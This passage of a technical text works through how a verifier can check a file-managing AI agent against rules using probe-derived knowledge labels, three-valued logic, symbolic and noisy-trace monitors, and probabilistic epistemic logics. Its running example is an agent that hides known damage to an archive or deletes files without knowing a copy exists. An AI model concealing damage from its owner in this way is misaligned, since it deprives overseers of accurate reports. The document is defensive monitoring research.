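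### Training a classifier on the whole history

The equivalent of TDM for R2 would be a classifier that takes the sequence of probe scores and tool calls so far and predicts whether the agent has already violated the requirement. It could learn that 50 similar scores from the same context provide little more evidence than one. For the coloured pillars, Li and colleagues used a version of TDM that predicts the propositions at each step and then combines these predictions over time. They found that this worked well with limited data, so it is a sensible starting point for agent traces.

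A whole-history classifier, however, is specific to one requirement. If the owner changes R2 to accept a single earlier report, the developer has to relabel the traces and train again, whereas with a label for each atom the owner only has to edit the formula. Li and colleagues also warn that some transitions may be too rare to learn, and an agent that conceals damage is likely to be such a case. The training traces may also contain no context that inverts the probe's readings, in which case the classifier could not have learned when to distrust a long run of consistent scores.

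## Leaving some labels undecided

A single threshold forces a label on every step, even when the score is close to uninformative. With two thresholds, the verifier can leave the doubtful cases open:

- at or above the upper threshold, the label is "knows"
- below the lower threshold, it is "does not know"
- in between, it is "undecided".

Thresholds of 0.9 and 0.3 leave 200 of the 1,000 deletions in the earlier table undecided, those with scores of 0.80 and 0.60. Of the 250 deletions where the agent does not know, 14 are still labeled "knows" (5.6%), and of the 750 where it does know, 24 are labeled "does not know" (3.2%). A single cutoff can match either rate but not both. At 0.95, α is 5.6% but β is 21.9%, and at 0.60, β is 3.2% but α is 29.6%.

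"Undecided" means that the verifier cannot tell whether the agent knows something. If the agent itself suspends belief about the copy, which a three-class probe can detect, then it does not know of the copy, and the correct label is "does not know".

### One cautious label for each polarity

For R1 and R2, the two thresholds have the following effect.

| | "Satisfied" requires | "Violated" requires |
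|---|---|---|
| R1 | a score of at least 0.9 at every deletion | a score below 0.3 at some deletion |
| R2 | a score below 0.3 at every step without a report | a score of at least 0.9 at some step without a report |

Running an ordinary checker twice gives the same verdicts. The cautious run counts every undecided label against the requirement, treating it as false for a positive atom and true for a negative one. The lenient run does the opposite. The verifier returns "satisfied" if the cautious run does, "violated" if the lenient run does, and "undecided" otherwise.

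Leaving some labels undecided removes the conflict between R2 and R3 over K corrupt. R3 allows an overwrite only if the agent knows of the damage, so a certificate for R3 depends on the upper threshold, while a certificate for R2 depends on the lower one. The developer can therefore be strict about both.

### Kleene's tables

The checker can also do this in one run by using truth tables with a third value, undecided. The logician Stephen Kleene introduced these tables in 1938 for computations that may never finish. These are the rows with an undecided value, and all others are the same as in ordinary logic.

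| a | b | ¬a | a ∧ b | a ∨ b | a → b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | undecided | false | undecided | true | undecided |
| false | undecided | true | false | undecided | true |
| undecided | true | undecided | undecided | true | true |
| undecided | false | undecided | false | undecided | undecided |
| undecided | undecided | undecided | undecided | undecided | undecided |

With false as 0, undecided as ½ and true as 1, "and" takes the minimum of its inputs and "or" takes the maximum. G applies "and" across the remaining steps, so it also takes the minimum, while F and O take the maximum.

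Here is the original five-step trace with invented scores for both atoms.

| Step | K copy | delete | delete → K copy | K corrupt | report | K corrupt → report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06, no | no | true | 0.04, no | no | true |
| 2 | 0.14, no | no | true | 0.05, no | no | true |
| 3 | 0.93, yes | no | true | 0.11, no | no | true |
| 4 | 0.88, undecided | no | true | 0.64, undecided | yes | true |
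| 5 | 0.71, undecided | yes | undecided | 0.95, yes | yes | true |

R2 is satisfied, because the agent reports at step 4 and the undecided label there makes no difference. R1 is undecided because of step 5. The more tolerant formula G(delete → O K copy) is satisfied, because the label at step 3 is "knows".

### Where the tables give up too early

Under these tables, "K p or not K p" is undecided whenever K p is undecided, even though it is true whether or not the agent knows p. This happens because the tables evaluate each half separately, without accounting for the fact that both depend on the same unknown.

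This matters for real requirements when an atom occurs with both polarities. Suppose K corrupt is undecided at a step where the agent overwrites the archived file without reporting any damage.

| K corrupt | R2: K corrupt → report | R3: overwrite → K corrupt | R2 and R3 together |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | violated | satisfied | violated |
| false | satisfied | violated | violated |
| undecided, by the tables | undecided | undecided | undecided |

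The agent has broken one of the two rules regardless of what it knew, but the checker's verdict is "undecided". The checker could try every combination of true and false for the undecided labels, but 30 such labels have over a billion combinations.

### Symbolic monitors

*Symbolic Runtime Verification for Monitoring under Uncertainties and Assumptions* (Kallwies, Leucker and Sánchez, 2022) avoids the problem by giving each unknown value a name and calculating with it. In the paper's opening example, a monitor checks that the last three readings of a processor's load add up to no more than 15. The first reading is missing but lies between 1 and 5, and the next three are 4, 5 and 7.

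A monitor that tracks only ranges puts the total of the first three readings between 10 and 14. It then adds 7 and subtracts the missing reading, which widens the range to between 12 and 20, so it cannot reach a verdict. A symbolic monitor represents the missing reading as x. The total goes from x + 9 to x + 9 + 7 − x = 16, which violates the limit. In the overwriting case, R2 requires ¬x and R3 requires x, which cannot both hold.

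At every step, the symbolic monitor does the following:

1. It adds the equations for that step, along with any assumptions the developer has declared.
2. It adds the new readings, which may be exact values, ranges or nothing at all.
3. It asks a constraint solver whether "true" and "false" are each still possible, and discards a verdict that is not.
4. It shortens the stored equations, keeping only what later steps can depend on.

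Kallwies and colleagues call a monitor sound if everything it concludes follows from the specification, assumptions and readings so far, and perfect if it also misses nothing that follows. Their method is sound and perfect without the shortening in the last step, but its memory use can then grow with every unknown. For purely Boolean specifications, they prove that a perfect monitor needs only a fixed amount of memory, because a fixed number of Boolean values has a limited number of combinations. The same holds for linear equations over real numbers, but not for specifications that mix the two. For those, they offer a monitor that is sound but not perfect. Knowledge labels and facts from tool calls are Boolean, so the result for purely Boolean specifications applies to the verifier.

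Assumptions can settle further verdicts. An agent that knows the copy is corrupt should also know that there is a copy, so a developer might declare K corrupt → K copy. At step 5 of the trace, K corrupt has the label "knows", so K copy becomes true and R1 is satisfied. But a statement can't be more probable than one it implies, so the scores of 0.95 for "corrupt" and 0.71 for "copy" can't both be right, and the verdict relies on the higher one.

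In one of their case studies, Kallwies and colleagues checked whether recorded car journeys were valid emissions tests. When they replaced exact values with ranges, the symbolic monitor and the range-based one reached the same final verdicts. When they removed values, neither monitor reached a verdict until the researchers added the assumption that quantities such as speed change little between readings. The symbolic monitor then gave the right answer with up to 4% of inputs missing. An undecided label is like a missing value. In the example above, 20% of labels are undecided, but many of an agent's labels do not affect the verdict, so this figure is not directly comparable to the 4%.

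### Unfinished traces and missing information

A monitor that runs alongside an agent can lack a verdict because the trace hasn't ended or because the monitor can't see something it needs. *Runtime Verification via Rational Monitor with Imperfect Information* (Ferrando and Malvone, 2024) separates these two cases. In its example, a simulated rover inspects barrels of nuclear waste, and the monitor cannot tell a cut in a barrel from a rust stain. The paper puts "cut" and "stain" in one group, which counts as true if both are present, false if both are absent, and has no value otherwise. An ordinary monitor would treat a cut it can't see as no cut, and in the example it wrongly certifies that the rover moved on from an undamaged barrel.

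Their monitor has six verdicts. Three are "satisfied", "violated", and "undefined", which means that no continuation can lead to either of the first two. The other three rule out only satisfaction, only violation, or nothing yet. For R1, an undecided label at a deletion permanently rules out "satisfied", so the owner learns immediately that waiting will not produce a certificate, although a later deletion could still lead to "violated".

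Ferrando and Malvone prove that whenever their monitor returns "satisfied" or "violated", a monitor with full information would return the same verdict. The proof works because, in their model, poor visibility can hide a fact but never misstate it. Tool logs nearly meet this condition, but a probe can also be wrong with high confidence.

### EDMon and corrupted traces

An undecided label is a gap at a known step, whereas a wrong label could be at any step. Ferguson, Logan and Standefer (2026), in *A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification*, deal with errors of this harder kind. Their logic, EDMon, describes a monitor that receives a trace over an unreliable channel. It adds three kinds of operator to temporal logic:

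- **Determines.** D A holds if A is true however the trace continues after the part sent so far. An ordinary monitor should return "satisfied" when D A holds and "violated" when D ¬A holds.
- **Observations.** ⟨obs⟩A holds if A will be true once the sender has transmitted one more step. A starred version allows any number of further steps.
- **Mutations.** ⟨cor⟩A holds if A is true of the trace after changing at most one of the states sent so far into any other state. With ⟨cor<sup>l</sup>⟩, up to l states may change. Other mutations lose a state, repeat one or swap two neighbours.

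D concerns what the transmitted steps determine, so it is different from the K in K copy. A wrong knowledge label is a mild corruption because it changes one atom and leaves the tool log intact.

Ferguson and colleagues call a property immune to a mutation if the mutation never changes the monitor's verdict. Almost no property is immune to corruption. A series of single changes can turn any finite trace into any other of the same length, so if no single change affects the verdict, all traces of that length must get the same verdict. R1 and R2 are therefore not immune to corruption.

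Missing steps do less damage, because some verdicts on an incomplete trace also hold for the full trace. If adding steps can never repair a violation of a property, a "violated" verdict still holds when the missing steps are restored. This applies to R1 and R2, since a bad deletion is a violation whatever happened around it. Likewise, a "satisfied" verdict still holds if extra steps can never break the property, as with F report. The paper also corrects an earlier classification of such properties, which claimed that only they have trustworthy verdicts.

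A property that counts events can still be checked when some labels are wrong, if the count has a margin. Call a step "concealed" if K corrupt is true and the agent does not report. If at most l states are mislabeled and the received trace has at least k + l concealed steps, the true trace has at least k. For example, if at most two states are mislabeled, three apparent concealments prove that at least one is real. Ferguson and colleagues show that any more sensitive test could report k concealed steps when the true trace has fewer. The test is an ordinary temporal formula that existing monitors can run.

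Certifying R2 is harder. If up to two labels may be wrong, the true trace can have two concealed steps even when the received trace has none. Adding a margin doesn't help, because R2 already allows no concealed steps and the limit can't go below zero.

The number of wrong labels in a trace also has no guaranteed limit. In the earlier example of 50 unreported steps with an α of 1%, if errors are independent, 39% of traces have at least one false "knows" label, but only 1.4% have three or more. Raising an alarm only after three concealed steps would then prevent most false alarms, but it would miss shorter concealments. If errors come in threes, however, up to one trace in six can have three false labels at the same α.

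### Fewer wrong verdicts, more undecided ones

Leaving some labels undecided gives sound verdicts only if the decided labels are all correct. This is realistic for messages between computers. *Runtime Verification over Out-of-order Streams* (2019) uses a third truth value for messages that arrive late or never. A cryptographic hash can reveal whether someone has altered a message, as the paper notes, but probe scores come with no comparable check.

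Leaving some labels undecided involves a tradeoff for the developer. The table shows the effect of applying different thresholds to the 1,000 deletions, along with the R1 verdicts calculated for traces with five deletions, assuming independent errors.

| "Knows" from | "Does not know" up to | Undecided labels | Wrong labels | Compliant trace: certified | Compliant trace: rejected | Compliant trace: undecided | Trace with one violation: certified |
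|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0 | 118 | 55% | 45% | 0% | 8.5% |
| 0.95 | 0.20 | 200 | 38 | 29% | 15% | 56% | 2.1% |
| 0.99 | 0.20 | 400 | 28 | 4% | 15% | 81% | 0.1% |
| 0.99 | 0.04 | 500 | 8 | 4% | 3% | 93% | 0.1% |

The widest band avoids most wrong verdicts mainly by leaving cases undecided. Even so, four deletions made without the relevant knowledge score 0.99 and pass. A wider band also does little when the context misleads the probe throughout, because the scores may then be both wrong and extreme.

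### What to do with an undecided verdict

Treating "undecided" as "satisfied" or as "violated" brings back a single threshold, so the third label is useful only if the owner responds to it differently.

Before a deletion happens, the verifier can hold the tool call and have the agent list the archive again, much as Ferrando and Malvone suggest having their rover take another picture. If the copy is there and the agent takes in the new listing, the deletion complies with R1, which only requires the agent to know before it acts. Asking for a second listing would be a poor response under R2, because an agent that had been concealing damage could report it afterward and appear never to have hidden anything.

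Scoring a finished trace's activations again adds little. A second model can read the trace, as in the Gemini cascade, or the owner can check the file server's records. The records prove a violation of R1 if they show that no copy existed at the time of the deletion, but the existence of a copy doesn't prove compliance.

Whether a check is worthwhile depends on its cost. Under the earlier prices, a wrong "knows" costs 90 minutes and a wrong "does not know" costs ten. If a check takes c minutes and always gives the right answer, leaving the label undecided is the cheapest choice when

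c/10 < s < 1 − c/90.

If a check takes one minute, labels with scores between 0.1 and 0.989 are left undecided. The errors and checks for the 1,000 deletions then take 4 × 90 + 4 × 10 + 500 × 1 = 900 minutes, compared with 2,900 for the best single cutoff. The undecided band disappears when a check takes nine minutes, so it isn't worth leaving a label undecided if the owner then has to spend ten minutes looking through the archive.

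When there are too many undecided labels to check them all, the order matters. Ferrando and Malvone give each missing distinction a resource requirement and a benefit, based on where its atoms occur in the formula, and choose the best set within a budget. In one example, telling cuts from stains takes 2 units, telling types of radiation apart takes 3, and the budget is 3. The monitor can't make both distinctions at once, but it can switch between them every two steps. It starts with radiation and finds a violation it would have missed by starting with cuts. For R1, only the labels at deletions are worth checking. Checking can stop at the first confirmed violation, but certifying compliance requires clearing every undecided deletion.

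Dropping the undecided cases can skew an owner's estimate of how often the agent violates R1. In the table of deletions, 30% of the undecided cases are violations, compared with 25% overall. A safer summary is a range that counts the undecided cases as compliant at the low end and as violations at the high end, though wrong labels among the decided cases can still put the true rate outside it.

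## Logics that keep the probabilities

With thresholds of 0.9 and 0.3, scores of 0.31 and 0.89 both become "undecided". The verifier could instead keep the scores and use a logic with formulas for both probability and knowledge.

### Knowledge and probability in one language

Fagin and Halpern (1994), in *Reasoning about knowledge and probability*, extend the possible-worlds definition of knowledge. Their structures keep the worlds and the relation ~ for each agent, and add a probability space for every agent i at every world s. The space has three parts:

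- a sample space S<sub>i,s</sub>, which is a set of worlds
- a collection of subsets of S<sub>i,s</sub> that have a probability, called the measurable sets
- a function μ<sub>i,s</sub> that gives each measurable set its probability.

The language contains propositions, "not", "and", K<sub>i</sub>, and inequalities about probabilities. With P in place of the original's w, the basic inequality has this meaning:

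(M, s) ⊨ P<sub>i</sub>(φ) ≥ b  if and only if  μ<sub>i,s</sub>({t ∈ S<sub>i,s</sub> : (M, t) ⊨ φ}) ≥ b.

Agent i gives φ a probability of at least b when the worlds in its sample space where φ holds have a total probability of at least b. Formulas can also contain weighted sums. For example, P<sub>a</sub>(copy) − 2·P<sub>a</sub>(corrupt) ≥ 0 means that agent a considers a copy at least twice as likely as a corrupt copy. Since φ may itself contain K or P, the language can express a combined operator,

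K<sub>i</sub><sup>b</sup> φ = K<sub>i</sub>(P<sub>i</sub>(φ) ≥ b),

which means that agent i knows that φ has a probability of at least b.

Perry's *Probability in Epistemic Knowledge* summarises the conditions that Fagin and Halpern consider adding. The most basic is that the sample space contains only worlds the agent considers possible, so K<sub>i</sub> φ implies P<sub>i</sub>(φ) = 1. Without this condition, an agent could give a positive probability to something it knows to be false.

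### Four worlds for the file agent

Suppose the file agent is about to delete report.pdf and the modeller distinguishes four possibilities. The modeller has excluded stale listings, so any listing the agent has taken in is accurate.

| World | Second copy | What the agent has to go on | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | exists | a listing that shows it | 0.71 |
| 2 | exists | only the folder's name, "backup" | 0.18 |
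| 3 | does not exist | only the folder's name, "backup" | 0.02 |
| 4 | does not exist | a listing without it | 0.09 |

The agent can't tell world 2 from world 3, but it can tell worlds 1 and 4 from all the others. Its probability for a statement is the share of weight on worlds where the statement holds, counting only the worlds it can't tell from the actual one. In worlds 2 and 3, its probability for a copy is 0.18/(0.18 + 0.02) = 0.9. K without a subscript still refers to the file agent.

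| Formula | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 | World 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| copy | true | true | false | false |
| K copy | true | false | false | false |
| value of P<sub>a</sub>(copy) | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| K(P<sub>a</sub>(copy) ≥ 0.9) | true | true | true | false |

In world 3, the agent knows that a copy has a probability of at least 0.9, although no copy exists. If the owner relaxed R1 to G(delete → K<sup>0.9</sup> copy), the agent could delete the file in world 3, lose it permanently, and still comply.

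This way of building a model comes from van Eijck and Schwarzentruber's *Epistemic Probability Logic Simplified*. They give each agent a "lottery", which assigns every world a positive weight, and define knowledge as a probability of 1. Because every weight is positive, an agent is certain only of what holds in every world it can't rule out. Knowledge therefore obeys all the standard laws for K, but belief defined by a lower threshold still isn't closed under conjunction.

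Agents may have different lotteries. An overconfident file agent, for instance, might give a copy 0.99 in worlds 2 and 3, where the verifier would give it 0.9. Van Eijck and Schwarzentruber prove that a model with several lotteries always has an equivalent with a single shared one, but the equivalent may need infinitely many worlds. This happens, for example, when neither of two agents can tell a world with a copy from a world without one, and one agent gives each world 1/2 while the other gives the copy world 1/3 and the no-copy world 2/3. In a finite equivalent with shared weights, adding up the weights over the first agent's groups of indistinguishable worlds would give the copy worlds and the no-copy worlds the same total weight. Adding them up over the second agent's groups would give the no-copy worlds twice the total weight of the copy worlds, and positive weights can't satisfy both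 conditions.

Van Eijck and Schwarzentruber show that evaluating a formula in a finite model takes polynomial time. The problem becomes PSPACE-complete, which is generally considered intractable, once formulas can also describe events that change what agents know. Choosing the worlds and weights, which the example above stipulated, is the difficult part.

### Which probability space to use

A model can specify what an agent knows without fixing the agent's probabilities. *Reasoning with Probabilities* (Pacuit and Sack, 2009) illustrates this with an example from Fagin and Halpern. One person receives a bit, 0 or 1, then tosses a fair coin and looks at it. He performs action s if the coin agrees with the bit (heads with 1, tails with 0), and action d otherwise. An observer sees neither the bit nor the coin, so she considers four worlds possible. The coin's odds are known, but nothing is known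 about how the bit was chosen.

| The observer's probability spaces | What she can conclude about action s |
|---|---|
| One space with all four worlds | heads has probability 1/2, but s has no probability |
| One space for each value of the bit | she knows that s has probability 1/2 |
| One space for each world | she knows that s has probability 0 or 1, but not which |

In the first row, assigning s a probability would constrain the probability of the bit, so s isn't measurable. Fagin and Halpern then use the inner measure, the probability of the largest measurable set contained in s, which is 0 here. Perry shows a similar gap in the Monty Hall problem. A contestant has picked door 1, and the host, who knows where the car is, opens door 2 and reveals a goat. Unless the contestant assumes something about how the host chooses when doors 2 and 3 both hide goats, the probability that the car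 is behind door 1 can be anything from 0 to 1/2.

The second row gives s the same probability for both values of the bit, but such unexplained choices can lead to different distributions. *A First-Order Logic for Reasoning about Knowledge and Probability* (2019) notes that an agent uses the same probability space in all the worlds it considers possible when no such choice affects the distribution. A file agent's situation involves many of these choices, such as whether a colleague decided to make a backup.

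Halpern and Tuttle (1993), in *Knowledge, probability, and adversaries*, relate the choice of an agent's probability space to what its opponent in a bet knows. Even odds on s are fair if the observer's opponent knows as little as she does, but not if the opponent has seen the bit and the coin, as in the third row. Similarly, the file agent's 0.9 for a folder called "backup" may be correct for ordinary folders, but it means little if an attacker chose the name to get the agent to delete something.

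The probabilities can belong to something other than the agents whose knowledge matters. *An Epistemic Analysis of Random Coordinated Attack* (2026) studies computer processes that must act together despite unreliable communication. It uses ordinary knowledge for the processes and attaches the probability spaces to the adversary. Similarly, a verifier with a probe has probabilities about another agent's knowledge.

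### Three statements about 0.9

Let v be a verifier that can't tell any of the four worlds apart and uses the same weights as the agent. The following statements are easy to confuse.

| Statement | Formula |
|---|---|
| The verifier gives probability 0.9 to "the agent knows of a copy" | P<sub>v</sub>(K copy) = 0.9 |
| The agent gives probability 0.9 to a copy | P<sub>a</sub>(copy) = 0.9 |
| The agent knows that a copy has probability 0.9 | K(P<sub>a</sub>(copy) = 0.9) |

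In the model, P<sub>v</sub>(K copy) is 0.71, the calibrated score from step 5. The verifier's probability that a copy exists is 0.89, and its probability that the agent assigns at least 0.9 to a copy existing is 0.91. With a cutoff of 0.9, whether the deletion passes therefore depends on which of these three probabilities is compared with the cutoff.

The agent can be certain when the verifier isn't, and vice versa. In world 1, the agent is certain of the copy, but the verifier assigns a probability of only 0.71 to the agent knowing about it. In world 2, the agent assigns the copy a probability of 0.9, but a perfect probe for K copy would return 0 because the agent doesn't know.

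The last two statements in the table are equivalent in van Eijck and Schwarzentruber's logic, where an agent always knows its own probabilities. They can differ in Fagin and Halpern's logic. Suppose the archive is on one of two servers, and the agent doesn't know which. One server still has 90% of its backups and the other has 50%. If the model has a separate probability space for each server, P<sub>a</sub>(copy) = 0.9 is true in the worlds where the archive is on the server with 90%, but the agent doesn't know this.

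A calibrated probe trained on knowledge labels can support P<sub>v</sub>(K copy) = 0.9. To support a claim about P<sub>a</sub>(copy), the developer would need a different training target, such as how often the agent asserts that a copy exists when rerun on the same context. Someone would still have to show that the number the probe estimates works as a degree of confidence when the model makes decisions. K(P<sub>a</sub>(copy) = 0.9) would also require evidence that the model keeps track of how sure it is, which Van Eijck and Schwarzentruber's axioms assume but do not show for language models.

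The logic takes the probability spaces as given, so a developer can't use it to determine which reading is correct. The developer can enter 0.71 as the agent's own probability for a copy or as the verifier's probability for K copy. Both choices produce a valid model, and the checker will compute exact answers in either. The developer can determine what the score refers to only from the probe's training labels and tests.

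The position of P in the requirement matters too. Compare:

- G(delete → P<sub>v</sub>(K copy) ≥ 0.9)
- P<sub>v</sub>(G(delete → K copy)) ≥ 0.9

The upper formula is equivalent to R1 with an ordinary threshold, because its inequality holds exactly when the calibrated score is at least 0.9, so it has no advantage over a label. The lower formula applies to the whole trace. If the agent deletes the earlier folder of ten files, each scored at 0.95, the upper formula is true, but the lower one is false if the errors are independent.

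### Adding time

The lower formula requires probabilities for whole runs. Van der Meyden has studied models that provide them, called probabilistic interpreted systems. Van der Meyden and Patra (2015), in *Undecidable Cases of Model Checking Probabilistic Temporal-Epistemic Logic*, construct one as follows:

1. Take a finite Markov chain, with a probability for each starting state and each transition, and specify what every agent observes in each state.
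2. Multiply the starting and transition probabilities along a path to get the path's probability.
3. Decide what the agents remember. With perfect recall, an agent's local state contains all its observations so far. Under the "clock semantics", it contains only the time and the current observation.
4. At each moment, compute an agent's probability for φ by conditioning on its local state. Of all the runs that fit what the agent remembers, weighted by probability, this is the share where φ holds.

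One logic combines the knowledge operator K and temporal operators with comparisons between probabilities, including an agent's current and initial ones. It can express, for instance, that the probability an eavesdropper assigns to a password is the same after watching an exchange as before.

Over unlimited time, an event can have probability 1 without an agent knowing that it will happen. Suppose a system has a positive chance of leaving its starting state at every step. It will eventually leave with probability 1, but a run in which it stays there forever is still possible, so an agent doesn't know that it will leave. This problem doesn't arise for a recorded trace of fixed length.

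A model checker would have to decide whether a formula holds in such a system. Van der Meyden and Patra prove that under perfect recall no algorithm can do this in general, even for a single agent and the formula

EF(Pr<sub>i</sub>(p) > c),

which means that on some run, agent i's probability for p at some point exceeds c. A probabilistic version of R1 has a similar form, since an agent violates it if some run reaches a deletion where the probability that there is no copy exceeds 0.1.

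Their proof uses probabilistic automata, machines that read a word letter by letter. Every letter a has a matrix A(a) that moves probability between the machine's states. Van der Meyden and Patra build a Markov chain in which the agent's observations are the letters. After the agent has observed a<sub>1</sub>, …, a<sub>m</sub>, its probability for p is

v<sub>0</sub> · A(a<sub>1</sub>) · … · A(a<sub>m</sub>) · v<sub>F</sub>,

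where v<sub>0</sub> is the starting distribution and v<sub>F</sub> marks the states where p holds. Asking whether any sequence of observations raises this above c is the same as asking whether the automaton accepts any word, which earlier work had shown to be undecidable. Without probabilities, a checker needs to track only which states the agent considers possible, and a finite system has finitely many such sets. The number of possible distributions over those states is unlimited.

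Weaker memory doesn't fully solve the problem. Under the clock semantics, asking whether a probability ever equals c can encode Skolem's problem, which asks whether a sequence ever reaches zero if each term is a fixed weighted sum of earlier terms. When van der Meyden and Patra wrote, Skolem's problem had been open since the 1930s. If formulas may also combine probabilities from different times in polynomials, the question becomes provably undecidable, even for one fixed chain with four states. The proof encodes Hilbert's tenth problem, which asks whether a polynomial equation has whole-number solutions.

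Several restrictions make the problem decidable again.

| Restriction | What remains decidable |
|---|---|
| No comparisons of probabilities | formulas about knowledge and time, even with perfect recall |
| Temporal operators with a limited reach, such as "within ten steps" | formulas about an agent's probabilities, with either kind of memory |
| Comparisons only with zero | whether an event ever has a positive probability, which depends only on which states the chain can reach |
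| Only the overall probability of an event, with no agents' probabilities | a rich temporal logic, except for a set of thresholds that can be made as small as desired |

Huang, Luo and van der Meyden introduced the restriction to a limited reach in 2011 and provided an implementation. The restriction suits an agent with a maximum number of steps. A verifier of recorded traces avoids the undecidability problem, because undecidability concerns all the runs a system could produce, of any length. But all of these methods require the Markov chain, and nobody has one for a language model agent.

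### Summing over label sequences

For a finished trace, the verifier can skip the model of the agent and work only with the unknown truth values. The tool log settles *delete* at each step, and only the knowledge atoms are uncertain. If x is a sequence of truth values for them, then

P(satisfied) = Σ P(x), summed over every x that makes the requirement true.

Suppose the agent deletes a.pdf, reads b.pdf, then deletes b.pdf, and K copy refers at each step to the file the agent is handling. The calibrated scores for K copy are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.8. K copy can be true or false at each step, so there are eight possible sequences, and R1 is satisfied in the two where K copy is true at both deletions. Each of the last three columns of the table gives a joint distribution over these sequences that is consistent with the scores.

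| Delete a.pdf | Read b.pdf | Delete b.pdf | R1 | Independent | Gaps in knowledge overlap | Gaps at the deletions never overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| knows | knows | knows | satisfied | 0.432 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| knows | does not | knows | satisfied | 0.288 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| knows | knows | does not | violated | 0.108 | 0 | 0 |
| knows | does not | does not | violated | 0.072 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| does not | knows | knows | violated | 0.048 | 0 | 0 |
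| does not | does not | knows | violated | 0.032 | 0 | 0.1 |
| does not | knows | does not | violated | 0.012 | 0 | 0 |
| does not | does not | does not | violated | 0.008 | 0.1 | 0 |
| **P(satisfied)** | | | | **0.72** | **0.8** | **0.7** |

Computing the sum requires the joint distribution of the three truth values, given everything the verifier has observed. The distribution has eight probabilities that add up to 1, so specifying it takes seven numbers, and the scores supply only three. For R1, one more number is enough, because the middle step doesn't matter. If the agent knows of b's copy in 85% of the cases where it knew of a's, the probability of compliance is 0.9 × 0.85 = 0.765. Without that number, the verifier can report only a range from 0.7 to 0.8.

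The three scores may not be quite the right inputs. Each is a probability given only the activations at its own step, but the sum needs probabilities given the whole trace. If the activations at the third step show that the agent misread the listing, it is also less likely that the agent had the knowledge at the first step.

A long trace has too many possible sequences of truth values to list. The verifier can avoid listing them by assuming that whether the agent knows something at one step depends only on whether it knew it at the previous step. It can then process the trace once, keeping a probability for each combination of the current truth value and the formula that remains after progression. The amount of computation grows in proportion to the length of the trace. For repeated readings of the same context, the developer also has to model the correlated errors described earlier.

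Summing also settles the earlier case that Kleene's tables left undecided, where the agent overwrites a file without reporting damage. R2 and R3 can't both hold in that case, so their joint probability is 0 whatever the score for K corrupt is.

### A margin is not a probability

Signal temporal logic also works with numbers over time, but it gives each formula a margin, called robustness, instead of only true or false. Its atoms compare a signal with a constant, such as s<sub>t</sub> ≥ 0.9, which has robustness s<sub>t</sub> − 0.9. "And" and G take the minimum, and "or" and F take the maximum. For R1, the result is the smallest margin at any deletion, so a value of 0.05 means that every deletion's score could fall by up to 0.05 without changing the verdict.

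| Scores at the deletions | Margin | P(satisfied), if independent |
|---|---|---|
| one at 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| ten at 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| nine at 0.999 and one at 0.89 | −0.01 | 0.88 |

Adding nine deletions as doubtful as the first leaves the margin unchanged, although the probability falls by more than a third. The trace in the last row fails the check but is much more likely to comply than the trace in the row above.

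In *Confidence over Time*, Mao, Venkat and colleagues (2026) apply signal temporal logic to a language model's reasoning. They divide a response into segments and use each segment's average token probability as the signal. An automated search then finds formulas that separate correct from incorrect responses, starting from simple patterns such as confidence staying above a level between two steps. They convert a formula's robustness ρ into a probability using σ(αρ + β), with α and β learned from labelled responses, much as in Platt scaling. The result estimates the probability that the answer is correct, not that the formula holds.

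Mao and colleagues report better calibration than the methods they compared against. The patterns for incorrect reasoning were similar across four benchmarks, while those for correct reasoning differed more. Within a task, the best confidence thresholds varied considerably from question to question, so they trained a second network to set them for each question. This suggests that a single threshold may not suit everything a file agent does.

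If probe scores replaced token probabilities, the margin for R1 would help find the deletion closest to the cutoff. Like any thresholded check, it needs no joint distribution, but that also means it can't show how uncertainty at several steps adds up.

### When the probabilities change a decision

Keeping the probabilities doesn't help an owner who decides about each deletion separately. If the total cost is the sum of the costs of individual mistakes, the expected total is the sum of the expected costs, even if the errors depend on one another. The best decision about each deletion then depends only on that deletion's score, and the cost rule already gives the right cutoff. The same applies to a guardrail that allows or blocks a single tool call.

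Keeping the probabilities helps when the owner decides about a whole trace. Suppose a session has 20 deletions, each scored at 0.99. All of them pass a threshold of 0.9, but if errors are independent, the probability that the session complies with R1 is only 0.82. If the earlier losses of 90 and ten minutes apply to whole sessions, the cutoff is again 0.9, so the owner should reject this session. The owner still applies a threshold, but only once, to the probability that the whole session complies, because the loss depends on whether it does.

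Other uses need no threshold. The owner can first review the traces least likely to satisfy R1, or estimate how many violate it. If 1,000 traces have an average probability of 0.82 of satisfying R1, the expected number of violating traces is 180, even if violations in different traces are related. To estimate this number from thresholded verdicts, the owner would first have to correct the count for false positives and false negatives.

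These figures depend on accurate calibration, and small errors in the scores compound as the trace gets longer. If the 20 scores of 0.99 should be 0.97, the probability of compliance is 0.54 instead of 0.82. A threshold of 0.9 on each label would give the same verdict in both cases. A developer can recalibrate the probability for the whole trace on labelled traces, which also corrects some of the error from a wrong assumption about dependence. But labelled traces are expensive, and a developer with enough of them could instead fit a curve to the margin, as Mao and colleagues do, and might not need the joint distribution.
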